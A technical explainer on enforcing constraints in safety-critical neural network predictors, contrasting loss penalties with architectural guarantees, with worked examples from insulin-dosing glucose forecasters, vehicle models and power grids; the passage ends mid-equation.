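# Soft Constraints from Regularisers and Hard Constraints in Network Structure for Safety-Critical Prediction

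## What does it mean for a prediction to obey a constraint?

Neural networks make predictions inside medical devices, vehicles and power grids, where people often already know a condition that a correct prediction must satisfy, such as a law of motion or the direction in which a drug acts. A *constraint* is a stated condition of this kind on a network's output. Engineers can impose one in two broad ways. They can add a penalty for violations during training, which pushes the network towards satisfying the constraint without guaranteeing it (a soft constraint), or they can build the network so that no setting of its adjustable numbers can violate the constraint (a hard constraint).

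An artificial pancreas, for example, delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies no longer make it. Insulin is the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts where it is heading and sets the dose, and a pump delivers the insulin. Because insulin lowers blood glucose, the predictions must obey the constraint that, all else equal, more insulin does not raise the predicted glucose. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) describes the danger of breaking this constraint. If the algorithm wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose, it may add insulin when glucose is already low, and the patient risks coma or death. The pump could not correct the mistake, because commercial devices at the time delivered only insulin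 and not glucagon, the hormone that raises blood glucose.

### The findings of 2019 and 2020

Much of the work on such rules goes back to two findings from several years ago. In *Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models*, Narasimhamurthy, Kushner and colleagues (2019) studied a network that predicts how a car will move, trained on real trajectories from AutoRally. Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018) introduced this research vehicle in *AutoRally* as an open platform for aggressive autonomous driving. By Newton's first law, a car at rest with no throttle stays at rest. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) recount in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* that the network predicted such a car would move. A platform for aggressive driving probably yields few recordings of a parked car, so errors there would have added little to the training loss, though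 this explanation is a guess. In *Learning and Verifying Conformant Data-Driven Models for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sankaranarayanan, Heckman and colleagues list two equally simple rules for car models: braking must never raise the speed, and on a flat road the speed must not rise when the driver touches neither pedal.

A year later, Kushner and colleagues trained three small networks on sensor and pump records from people with type 1 diabetes. Each network used the last 30 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses to predict glucose an hour ahead. Two of the three broke the insulin rule. In the worst case, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the prediction by roughly 25 mg/dL.

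One of their examples uses glucose readings from an actual patient. Over half an hour the readings fell from 81 to 72 mg/dL and then to 43, far below the 70 mg/dL at which hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) begins. Given a dose of 0.21 units a quarter of an hour earlier, the network predicted 181.4 mg/dL. Given 0.31 units and otherwise identical inputs, it predicted 207.7. An algorithm relying on this network would have had a reason to give insulin to someone who urgently needed sugar. This was not an isolated case. When Kushner and colleagues restricted the search to 10,800 glucose histories from the trial, the worst violations were about as large as those they had found among all physiologically reasonable histories.

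Ordinary test error did not reveal which networks broke the rule. The two that did had root-mean-square errors (a typical size of error that weights large misses more heavily) of 46 and 47 mg/dL. The third network, which restricts the signs of some weights and never broke the rule, had an error of 46 mg/dL. Assuming that glucose stays at its current level gave an error of 56 mg/dL.

Meals are probably the source of the error. People take a large dose of insulin before a meal, and the meal then raises their glucose. The network's inputs include the dose but no reliable record of the food, so a network fitted to these data can wrongly predict that insulin raises glucose. Kushner and colleagues discarded stretches in which a meal came between the inputs and the predicted value, but this filter cannot catch meals that nobody logged.

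Newer networks still have the problem. Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, trained a separate model for each patient in two groups, one from Manchester and one from the public OhioT1DM dataset. With ordinary training, predicted glucose rose with the insulin dose for 3 of 13 Manchester patients and 3 of 12 OhioT1DM patients. The ordinarily trained models also had the lowest error of the study's neural networks when predicting five minutes ahead.

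### From data to weights

Training helps explain how an accurate network can get the direction of insulin's effect wrong. A neural network is a function $f_w(x)$. Here the input $x$ consists of seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses, and the *weights* $w$ are adjustable numbers. The simplest of the 2020 networks has two layers of eight units each. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. A final unit combines the results into one predicted glucose value. The network has about 200 weights, counting the constants.

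Training looks for weights that make the predictions match the records. The *loss* measures the mismatch, commonly as a mean squared error over the $N$ training examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f_w(x_i) - y_i\big)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the glucose value that the sensor later recorded. *Stochastic gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the algorithm draws a random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w)$, with a small step size $\eta$. Kushner and colleagues used Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight, and went through the data 100,000 times.

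The insulin rule is not part of this loop, so gradient descent corrects a violation only where the violation also makes predictions worse on the training records. If those records show glucose rising after insulin, gradient descent may push the model towards violating the rule.

A *regulariser* is any term or procedure added to training that favours some functions over others. A familiar one adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which favours functions that change gently. A regulariser need not be a formula: Ibrahim and colleagues blanked out glucose readings at random during training, so that the network could not get by on copying recent glucose. Neither of these mentions a rule. A *penalty* does, because it is a regulariser that grows with the violation of one particular constraint. Training then minimises

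$$L(w) + \lambda\, P(w),$$

where $P(w)$ measures how badly the network breaks the constraint on the training inputs and the *penalty weight* $\lambda$ sets how much that counts against prediction error. This is what "soft constraint" means from here on.

The *feasible set* for an input is the set of all outputs that meet the constraints for that input. For the parked car it is a single point, the car's present state. If a glucose prediction has to stay within the range of the sensor, the feasible set is the interval from 40 to 400 mg/dL. The insulin rule is a little more awkward, because it compares two predictions. Once the network has predicted 181.4 for the smaller dose, the feasible set for the larger dose is everything up to 181.4. The prediction of 207.7 lies outside it by 26.3 mg/dL, and that distance is the *violation*. In symbols, if $x'$ is the input $x$ with some insulin added,

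$$v(x, x') = \max\big(0,\; f_w(x') - f_w(x)\big).$$

By this definition, a predictor that ignores insulin has no violations. Ibrahim and colleagues included one that repeats the last glucose reading as its forecast, and at one and two hours ahead it had a lower error than every neural network they trained. So a predictor can obey the rule without getting the effect of insulin right, and a low forecasting error doesn't guarantee either.

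### Three strengths of claim

"The network obeys the insulin rule" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always make clear which one they have shown. We write $v(x)$ for the violation at an input $x$. For the insulin rule, this is the largest violation that any permitted extra dose produces.

1. The constraint holds *on average*: over inputs drawn from some distribution, the mean of $v(x)$ is small.
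2. The constraint holds *on the training points*: $v(x_i) = 0$ for each of the $N$ training inputs.
3. The constraint holds *for every input in a stated region* $D$: $v(x) = 0$ for all $x$ in $D$.

An average can hide violations of a constraint. If a network breaks the insulin rule by 26.3 mg/dL on one input in a thousand and obeys it on the rest, its mean violation is 0.026 mg/dL, which looks negligible. Some averages hide even more because right and wrong responses cancel. When Ibrahim and colleagues added a penalty for wrong-way responses, predicted glucose in the Manchester group changed by −5.24 mg/dL per extra unit of insulin, averaged over patients. That is the correct direction, but for one of the 13 patients the model still predicted that glucose would rise with more insulin.

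The training-point claim rules out such exceptions only at a finite list of inputs. Readings and doses vary more or less continuously, so nearly every input a device receives in use will be missing from that list.

Only the region claim covers untested inputs, and it means little unless the region is specified. In the region Kushner and colleagues specify, glucose readings lie between 40 and 400 mg/dL and change by at most 25 mg/dL between consecutive readings. One insulin dose can be up to 5 units, while the others are at most 0.1. In *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, the region is a box in a space of five inputs, chosen to match a definition of a clinically viable patient. Researchers can support a region claim by formally verifying the finished network, which covers all inputs in the region at once, or by choosing a network structure that makes the claim true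 from the start.

If a model obeys a constraint throughout a region, it also obeys the constraint at every training point in that region, and its average violation in use is zero as long as the inputs stay inside the region. But obeying the constraint at the training points, or having an average violation of zero in use, does not guarantee that the model obeys it throughout the region.

### Where the methods stand

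A penalty alone guarantees none of the three claims. Gradient descent balances violations against prediction error, so where the data conflict strongly with the rule, the lowest total may include some violation even on the training points. A penalty usually reduces violations on average, but researchers have to measure that improvement. Ibrahim and colleagues say their own penalty does not guarantee the right direction everywhere.

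In *constrained training*, Sridhar and colleagues minimise prediction error *subject to* the constraint, rather than trading one off against the other. The training algorithm raises or lowers the weight on each constraint until the network meets a stated limit on violations in the training data. If it succeeds and the limit is zero, the training-point claim holds. Researchers can also add inputs with no recorded outcome, since checking a rule often doesn't require one, but the set of inputs checked remains finite. The usual algorithm, the augmented Lagrangian method, does not always succeed, and Sridhar and colleagues note that it lacks guarantees for deep networks with non-convex constraints.

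A *built-in constraint* gives the region claim. In the third network of Kushner and colleagues, for example, the signs of the weights ensure that an increase in insulin can never raise the prediction. This holds for every input and every weight setting the design permits, so it does not depend on how training went. Some built-in constraints cover only certain inputs, and the region must then be stated here too. From here on, "hard constraint" means a built-in constraint.

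Other authors use "hard" differently. Sridhar and colleagues list several methods that, by their account, all rely on the augmented Lagrangian method. Two of the listed papers, by Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) and by Lu and colleagues (2021), have "hard constraints" in their titles. In that usage, "hard" means that the training problem requires the constraint to be satisfied rather than merely favouring it, but the trained network may still violate it on a new input. Words like "guarantee" need the same care. *RACER* (2023) presents a network that predicts how a driver follows the car ahead. Its comparison with other methods places the driving constraints in the loss, reports zero violations and rates the safety guarantees as "Complete". That is a good result for the inputs tested, but a loss term alone cannot ensure that the constraints hold for other inputs.

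### Measuring violations, and what happens when the inputs change

Researchers report violations as a maximum, a mean or a count, and the choice can change which network looks better. Suppose the network above violates the constraint by 26.3 mg/dL on one of a thousand test inputs, while a second network violates it by 0.03 mg/dL on all thousand. The first has a slightly lower mean violation (0.026 against 0.03 mg/dL) and far fewer violations (1 against 1,000), but the second has a much lower maximum (0.03 against 26.3 mg/dL). For an insulin pump, the maximum is surely the most important measure. Sridhar and colleagues report both maximum and average violation in their later tests on car, glucose and drone models. Ibrahim and colleagues check the companion rule that more carbohydrate should raise glucose by counting how many of three increases in the dose fail to raise the prediction, but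 this count doesn't measure the size of each failure.

The maximum over a region of inputs can also be larger than the maximum over the test inputs in it. Finding the true maximum, or at least an upper bound on it, requires formal verification or an argument from the network's structure.

Figures from test data apply in use only if the inputs there resemble the test inputs. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs in use and those in training. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives an example in which a network controls a simulated car rather than making predictions. The car in front rarely brakes hard in the default simulation, so a network trained there had almost no experience of emergency stops. When the car in front did make an emergency stop, this network crashed in 996 of 1,000 cases.

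Distribution shift can occur even when every reading lies within the range of the training data. Only 6% of the glucose readings in the data for the 2020 networks were in the hypoglycaemic range, and the two networks that broke the insulin rule did so by a larger margin in the low and normal ranges than in the high range. A patient who spends more time with low glucose than the people in the trial did would get the worst of those errors more often.

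## How does a penalty in the loss steer training?

Most regularisers don't enforce any particular rule. *Weight decay*, the sum of squared weights mentioned earlier, keeps the weights within some radius of zero, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. *Early stopping* needs no formula. It ends training once the error on held-out records stops falling, ideally before the network starts to fit noise. Both favour simple functions, but a simple function can still break a rule. For example, a straight line on which glucose rises gently with insulin has small weights and fits very little noise, but it breaks the rule that more insulin should not raise glucose.

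A penalty adds information that the training records may lack or even contradict. It changes the weights the same way the records do, through the gradient of the loss.

### One step of gradient descent

Let $y$ stand for a single prediction with an upper limit of 10, and suppose the recorded value is 12, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. With a squared penalty, the loss for this example is

$$(y-12)^2 + \lambda \max(0,\, y-10)^2,$$

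and its slope is

$$2(y-12) + 2\lambda \max(0,\, y-10).$$

Suppose the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 9 and the network predicts $y = 11$, which breaks the limit by 1. The record contributes a slope of −2 and the penalty a slope of +18, for a total of +16. The loss rises with $y$, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 lowers $y$ by 0.16. If the network predicts 9, the record contributes −6 and the penalty contributes nothing. The step raises $y$ by 0.06, towards the limit, whatever the penalty weight.

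In a network, gradient descent changes the weights rather than $y$ itself. The update for the violating prediction is $w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot 16 \cdot \nabla_w f_w(x)$, so the weights that influence this output most change most. The same weights produce every other prediction, so a step that corrects one output can push another over its limit. The penalty acts on the new violation only after it occurs.

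Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, call this constraint drift. They trained small networks on 100 noisy points to fit a curve that must never fall, even though the underlying data slope slightly downwards in one stretch. Without a penalty, the fitted curve fell at 24% of 10,000 test points. Adding one reduced this to 0.6%, and reduced the steepest fall from 1.2 to about 0.0003. Still, only 2 of 100 training runs with the penalty ended with no violations. Whether the remaining violations matter depends on the use. In pricing financial options, their main application, even a slight inconsistency between prices is a serious fault.

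One remedy is a term that also acts inside the feasible set. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026), which trains a network to imitate a slower control algorithm, uses a logarithmic barrier that grows steeply as an output approaches its limit from the permitted side. The barrier gives no usable slope once the output has crossed the limit, so the loss also includes a squared penalty. A final layer then enforces the limits.

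### Why a squared penalty stops short of the limit

Training on the example above settles where the two slopes cancel. For $y$ above 10, this means $2(y-12) + 2\lambda(y-10) = 0$, which gives

$$y = \frac{12 + 10\lambda}{1+\lambda} = 10 + \frac{2}{1+\lambda}.$$

Penalty weights of 1, 9 and 99 give $y$ values of 11, 10.2 and 10.02. No finite weight gives exactly 10, because the squared penalty has zero slope at that limit and rises only above it. The record's loss has a slope of −4 there, so moving $y$ slightly above 10 reduces the total loss.

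A penalty proportional to the violation, $\lambda \max(0, y-10)$, has slope $\lambda$ everywhere above the limit, however small the violation, so the total slope just above 10 is $\lambda - 4$. If $\lambda$ is below 4, the loss keeps falling as $y$ passes 10, and $y$ settles at $12 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 4 or more, the loss rises as soon as $y$ passes 10. It also rises when $y$ drops below 10, because the prediction moves further from the recorded value of 12. The minimum is therefore at exactly 10 for every $\lambda$ of 4 or more.

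| Penalty weight | Squared penalty | Proportional penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 10 |
| 9 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 99 | 10.02 | 10 |

The threshold of 4 is the rate at which the best attainable error falls as the limit loosens. With a limit of 10, the best squared error is 4. With a limit of 10.1, it is 3.61, a drop of 0.39 for a tenth of a unit. Optimisation theory calls this rate the *Lagrange multiplier* of the constraint. A proportional penalty is exact when each unit of violation adds at least as much to the loss as it removes from the error.

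With many constraints, *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that the penalised problem has exactly the same best solutions as the constrained one if the weight on each constraint exceeds that constraint's multiplier and the loss meets a further condition. If all the constraints share one weight, setting it by the largest multiplier is enough, as *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) notes for the standard theory.

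Engineers rarely know the multipliers in advance, and the penalty weight is hard to choose without them. The theorem also concerns the best solution, which gradient descent may not find. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) shows that the two problems have the same minima when the loss and the constraints are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Wiedemann and colleagues used a proportional penalty in the test above, and 98 of the 100 runs still ended with some violation.

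Squared penalties nonetheless remain common, probably because they are smooth. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) points out that, for rules like the insulin rule, a squared penalty on sampled pairs of inputs does not guarantee the right order even for those pairs. Dener, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Training neural networks under physical constraints using a stochastic augmented Lagrangian approach*, describe the same shortfall in a simulation of fusion plasma. Their earlier network, trained with a fixed squared penalty, conserved mass, momentum and energy better than an unpenalised one, but the violations stayed well above what they could accept. The simulation applies the network thousands of times in a row, so it needs relative errors of around $10^{-5}$ per application.

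A safety margin helps in the small example. If the squared penalty starts at 9.8 instead of 10, a penalty weight of 10 puts the minimum of the loss at $(12 + 98)/11 = 10$ exactly. But the right margin depends on how far the data push the prediction above the limit, so the margin of 0.2 that works for a record of 12 would be too small for a record of 15.

### Why not use an enormous weight?

Raising the weight on a squared penalty can, in theory, bring the violation arbitrarily close to zero. But a large weight makes the loss very steep on one side of the limit while it stays shallow on the other, and gradient descent works poorly on such a loss.

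With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 99$, the slope of the loss at a prediction of $y = 11$ is 196, so one step of size 0.1 moves $y$ to −8.6. Below the limit of 10, the penalty is zero and only the error against the record moves $y$, which takes eleven steps to rise above 10 again. The penalty then pushes it back down to about 6. To avoid this, the step size has to be below $1/(1+\lambda)$, or 0.01 here. A step size of 0.005 stops the bouncing, but $y$ then takes 179 steps to climb from 0 to the limit, compared with 9 at a step size of 0.1.

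A proportional penalty has a related problem because its slope jumps at the limit instead of falling gradually to zero. With a weight of 5 and a step size of 0.1, $y$ moves back and forth across 10 by up to about 0.3 and never settles. Shrinking the step size over time fixes this. With a weight of 100 and the same step size of 0.1, a prediction of 10.01 drops to 0.4 in one step. Every weight above 4 gives the same minimum, but a weight far above 4 makes it much harder to reach.

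Balancing the loss terms is more delicate in a network, which usually has one overall step size for thousands of weights and many loss terms. *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025) trains a network to predict the state of a power grid and penalises violations of the equations that link voltages to power. It trains the network without the penalty first, then fine-tunes it with a penalty weight of $10^{-8}$. Using the weighted penalty from the start depended heavily on the settings and took far longer, with little benefit. A weight of $10^{-8}$ doesn't necessarily make the penalty weak, because the penalty's size also depends on the units of the violation. Switching from megawatts to kilowatts multiplies every squared violation by a million. *ENFORCE* (2025) also lists differences of scale between loss terms as a known difficulty of the approach.

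### Turning rules into penalties

Output limits are the easiest case. In a power grid, *optimal power flow* is the task of finding the cheapest output for each generator that meets demand without overloading any equipment. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, measure the violation for a generator with predicted output $\hat P$ as

$$\max(\hat P - P^{\max},\; P^{\min} - \hat P,\; 0),$$

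and one of the standard methods they compare adds violations of such limits to the loss with fixed weights. In driving, *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction* (2025) penalises predicted actions, such as accelerations, that fall outside bounds set by experts. A further term penalises predicted positions outside the drivable area.

The insulin rule concerns a direction of change, so the penalty can act on a derivative. If $u$ is the insulin dose, the rule requires $\partial f_w/\partial u \le 0$, and the penalty is $\max(0, \partial f_w/\partial u)$, averaged over the training inputs. The software that computes gradients for training can also compute this derivative. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) proposed a loss of this kind, and *WTNN* (2025) adapts it to predicting vehicle survival.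 The penalty can instead act on the difference between two predictions, as in the violation $v(x,x')$ defined earlier. This tests a dose increase of realistic size, whereas the derivative covers only an infinitesimal one.

Logical rules need more work, because "true" and "false" have no slope. The usual solution is to compute a degree of truth from the network's confidences. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a detector that labels objects in a video, with the rule that anything labelled "moving" must also be a car. Suppose the network assigns a confidence of 0.7 to "moving" and 0.1 to "car". There are several ways to score this:

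- Stoian and colleagues rewrite the rule as "not moving, or a car". In one of their versions, "or" becomes a maximum, so the degree of truth is $\max(1 - 0.7,\, 0.1) = 0.3$ and the loss is 0.7.
- DL2, a system that *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) describes, turns $a \le b$ into $\max(a-b, 0)$, "and" into a sum and "or" into a product. If the rule requires the confidence in "moving" not to exceed the confidence in "car", the loss is 0.6.
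- The *semantic loss* of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treats the confidences as independent probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the chance that the rule holds. That chance is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.37$, so the loss is 0.99.

These formulas steer training differently. With the maximum, only the larger term affects the gradient, so descent lowers the confidence in "moving" and leaves "car" alone. The DL2 formula and the semantic loss lower "moving" and raise "car" together. The semantic loss also has the same value for logically equivalent versions of a rule, a property Xu and colleagues found was missing from the fuzzy logic they tried.

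A logical rule can improve training even on unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. They added a penalty, called the semantic loss, that encodes the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. However, a general regulariser that favours confident predictions reached 96.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on the logical form of the rule. When all the labels were available, the semantic loss made almost no difference.

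Stoian and colleagues saw a similar pattern with 243 rules for road scenes. Their best versions raised the detection score (mean average precision) by 1.85 points with 10% of the labels and by 3.95 points with 20%. With all the labels, two of the three versions did slightly worse than ordinary training. These figures measure accuracy, not how often the networks still broke the rules.

A differential equation becomes a penalty through its *residual*, the amount by which the network's outputs fail to satisfy it. Networks trained this way are called *physics-informed*. De Carli, Licini and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Biological-Informed Recurrent Neural Networks for Glucose-Insulin Dynamics Modeling*, start from a standard model in which glucose $G$ changes as

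$$\frac{dG}{dt} = p_0 - p_1 G - p_2 I + p_3 C,$$

where $I$ describes the insulin at work in the body, $C$ the carbohydrate entering the blood, and the $p$'s are constants for the patient. The network predicts all of these quantities minute by minute. With a time step $T$ of one minute, the residual for glucose is

$$r_k = \hat G_{k+1} - \hat G_k - T\,(p_0 - p_1 \hat G_k - p_2 \hat I_k + p_3 \hat C_k),$$

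and the penalty is the mean of the squared residuals, including those of four companion equations. A further penalty applies when a quantity such as absorbed carbohydrate turns negative. De Carli and colleagues evaluate that penalty at only a random share of the time steps, because they found that this looser treatment helped training converge. They also use early stopping, so the same run contains a general regulariser and several penalties aimed at particular rules.

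### What penalties are good for

These examples show that a penalty only requires the rule to yield a number with a usable slope, and even logical rules can be written this way. *ENFORCE*, which proposes a method of hard enforcement, acknowledges that soft constraints place no restriction on how complex the rule is. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026), which also proposes a hard method, lists the scope of penalties as "any" constraint in its comparison. A penalty leaves the architecture unchanged, so a team can add a rule to an existing network by changing a few lines of its training code.

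The finished network also makes predictions as fast as before, because the penalty is used only during training. It can make training much more demanding, however. Stoian and colleagues estimate that the standard way of computing their logical losses would take over 100 GiB of graphics memory, which they cut to under 25 GiB. In the power-grid comparison, methods that correct each prediction afterwards need extra computation every time, but Liu and colleagues found that on heavily loaded grids the results stayed within limits mostly because of this correction, not because of how the network had learned.

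Penalties can also be used with rules that are only approximately true. The equation De Carli and colleagues use is a simplification that ignores how a patient's response to insulin varies over the day. A network forced to obey it exactly could predict no better than the equation. Their penalised network can depart from the equation where the data do not fit it, and on simulated patients it predicted glucose more accurately than the linear model that supplied the penalty.

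Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, tested this tolerance on artificial data with a rising trend and random local bumps, and on ride-hailing trips in Chicago. They report that even a modest penalty for breaking the trend improved predictions across several architectures. But their penalty compares the predictions with a fitted straight line, so it also penalises a curve that keeps rising but flattens out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from pushing predictions towards a straight line.

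### A glucose forecaster that learned the right direction

One of the clearest recent successes involves the insulin rule. In *Interventional Flow Matching*, Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026) trained a network on 80 simulated adults with type 1 diabetes and tested it on others. The network receives a week of history and a plan for insulin and food, then forecasts glucose for the next two hours. To make each forecast, it starts with random noise and moves it along a learned velocity. The penalty acts on the derivatives of this velocity with respect to insulin and carbohydrate.

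The penalty applies to any derivative outside a range that excludes zero, so a network is penalised if its predictions don't depend on insulin. The penalty is also calculated separately at each time step, so a larger correct response at one step cannot offset a wrong response at another.

To test the result, Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues added 2 units of insulin or 50 grams of carbohydrate to the plan and checked which way the forecast moved:

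| | No penalty | Penalty weight 0.1 | Penalty weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses in the right direction | 0.478 | 0.936 | 0.938 |
| Share of time steps with both responses right | 0.002 | 0.914 | 0.918 |
| Error at 30 minutes (mg/dL) | 8.8 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Error at 120 minutes (mg/dL) | 18.3 | 23.5 | 24.9 |

Without the penalty, the forecast at nearly every time step moved in the right direction for one treatment but not for the other. Every run used weight decay, so a general preference for small weights did not teach the network the rule. Adding the penalty did, and changing its weight tenfold made little difference. The score of 0.938 is close to the maximum of about 0.96. A perfect score is impossible because the model spreads each dose out over time, and the dose has no effect yet at the first of the 24 forecast steps.

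With the penalty, the error at two hours rose by about a third. Such an increase is not inherent in penalties. A more conventional recurrent network in the same study, trained with a different penalty that ranks the outcomes of alternative plans, had an error of only 13.1 mg/dL at two hours. Its predictions still moved in the right direction 90% of the time, although they responded less strongly to carbohydrate. All of these patients were simulated and had complete meal records. Missing meal records are a likely reason why networks trained on real patients get the direction of insulin's effect wrong. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues also state that their penalty does not guarantee the right response for every history and every plan.

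## Can the penalty weight be set so that the constraint holds?

Engineers rarely know the right penalty weight in advance, so they usually choose one, train, check the violations and try again. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is often the wrong default for a rule that has to hold, because a suitable weight may not exist, and if one does, finding it can take many training runs. They prefer to have the training algorithm adjust the weight during training.

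Their criticism concerns one form of loss. Let $f$ be the prediction error and $g$ the quantity that a rule limits, so that the rule is $g \le \varepsilon$. A *fixed weighted sum* is

$$f + \lambda g,$$

with $\lambda$ chosen before training. The penalties described so far are zero whenever the rule holds, whereas this sum keeps pushing $g$ down even after it has dropped below the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which act only on the violation. Part of their case therefore does not apply to the earlier penalties.

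### When one weight is right

In the earlier example, with a recorded value of 12 and a limit of 10, the weighted sum $(y-12)^2 + \lambda y$ is smallest at $y = 12 - \lambda/2$. Only a weight of 4 gives exactly 10. A weight of 5 gives 9.5, which obeys the limit but is further from the recorded value than necessary. With the proportional penalty, the prediction stayed at 10 for any weight above 4.

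The number 4 is the Lagrange multiplier from before. Ramirez and colleagues prove more generally that when $f$ and $g$ are convex and multipliers exist, the best feasible solution also minimises the weighted sum that uses those multipliers as weights. So fixed weights have a justification in convex problems. But the multiplier depends on the data. With a record of 15 instead of 12, it would have been 10.

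### When no weight is right

Without convexity, there may be no correct weight. The counterexample is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The cosine falls as $x$ grows, so the minimum is at the largest $x$ the constraint allows, $x^* = \arcsin \varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ this is $\pi/6$, or about 0.52, where the cosine is 0.87.

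The weighted sum is $P(x) = \cos x + \lambda \sin x$, and its second derivative is

$$P''(x) = -\cos x - \lambda \sin x.$$

This is negative for every $\lambda \ge 0$ and every $x$ below $\pi/2$, so $P$ is concave and its minimum must be at one end of the interval, where $P(0) = 1$ and $P(\pi/2) = \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and exceeds the limit. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is well within the limit but the cosine takes its worst value. At $\lambda = 1$ both ends are minima, so no weight puts the minimum at $\arcsin \varepsilon$.

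Even setting the penalty weight to the multiplier fails here. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the multiplier is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2} \approx 0.58$. With that weight, the slope of $P$ at $x^*$ is zero, but $x^*$ is a maximum of $P$ rather than a minimum.

A penalty on the violation alone does better. For example, $\cos x + \lambda \max(0, \sin x - 0.5)$ equals 0.87 at $\pi/6$ and $\lambda/2$ at $\pi/2$, so for any weight above about 1.73 the lowest point is the correct one, $\pi/6$. This threshold is three times the multiplier. A weight just above the multiplier is not enough here because the problem isn't convex. Even with a large enough weight, gradient descent can miss the solution. With a weight of 2, a run that starts above $x \approx 1.11$ moves to $\pi/2$ and stays there.

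The counterexample proves that fixed weighted sums can fail, but not that they often do in networks. Ramirez and colleagues note that checking for the problem would require knowing the best trade-offs between $f$ and $g$ near the limit, which amounts to solving the constrained problem first. They did find a usable weight in one experiment, where they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. They searched for the weight by repeated bisection, starting with weights of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active. The search needed five more training runs to reach 50.5%, which they accepted as close enough. Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so overshooting the target barely affected it.

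They also object that changing a weight can relax a safety requirement without reviewers noticing. Lowering the weight on the insulin rule from 1 to 0.1 looks like routine tuning, whereas any reviewer could see that raising the permitted violation from 0 to 5 mg/dL relaxes the requirement. This objection applies to violation penalties too, because their weights don't specify a permitted level of violation either.

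### A weight that moves during training

The alternative starts from the *Lagrangian*, $f + \lambda(g - \varepsilon)$, and treats $\lambda$ as a second thing to learn. After each look at the constraint, the algorithm updates the multiplier and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the network's weights $w$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda (g(w) - \varepsilon)\big), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\nabla f(w) + \lambda \nabla g(w)\big).$$

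The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the network violates the constraint and falls while the network satisfies it with a margin. The *dual step size* $\eta_\lambda$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. If $\eta_\lambda$ is zero, $\lambda$ stays constant and the method is again a fixed weighted sum.

The multiplier $\lambda$ adds up every past violation. As Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) describe in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, a long spell of violations makes the multiplier large, and it stays large for a while after the constraint is met, so training overshoots. The multiplier then falls too far, and the violations return.

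The example with the limit of 10 shows this on a small scale. It starts at $y = 12$ and $\lambda = 0$, with a step size of 0.1 for $y$ and a dual step size of 1. The correct final values are $y = 10$ and $\lambda = 4$.

| Step | $\lambda$, plain | $y$, plain | $\lambda$, damped | $y$, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.26 | 11.04 | 3.16 | 11.33 |
| 6 | 7.10 | 9.84 | 3.56 | 10.81 |
| 9 | 5.94 | 9.34 | 3.74 | 10.49 |
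| 19 | 3.38 | 10.22 | 3.95 | 10.09 |
| 30 | 4.13 | 9.93 | 3.99 | 10.01 |

In the plain run, $\lambda$ is already above 4 at the third step but keeps rising for as long as $y$ is above 10. The damped run adds a term for the change in the violation since the last step. With $e_t = g(w_t) - \varepsilon$, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda e_t + \kappa\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\big),$$

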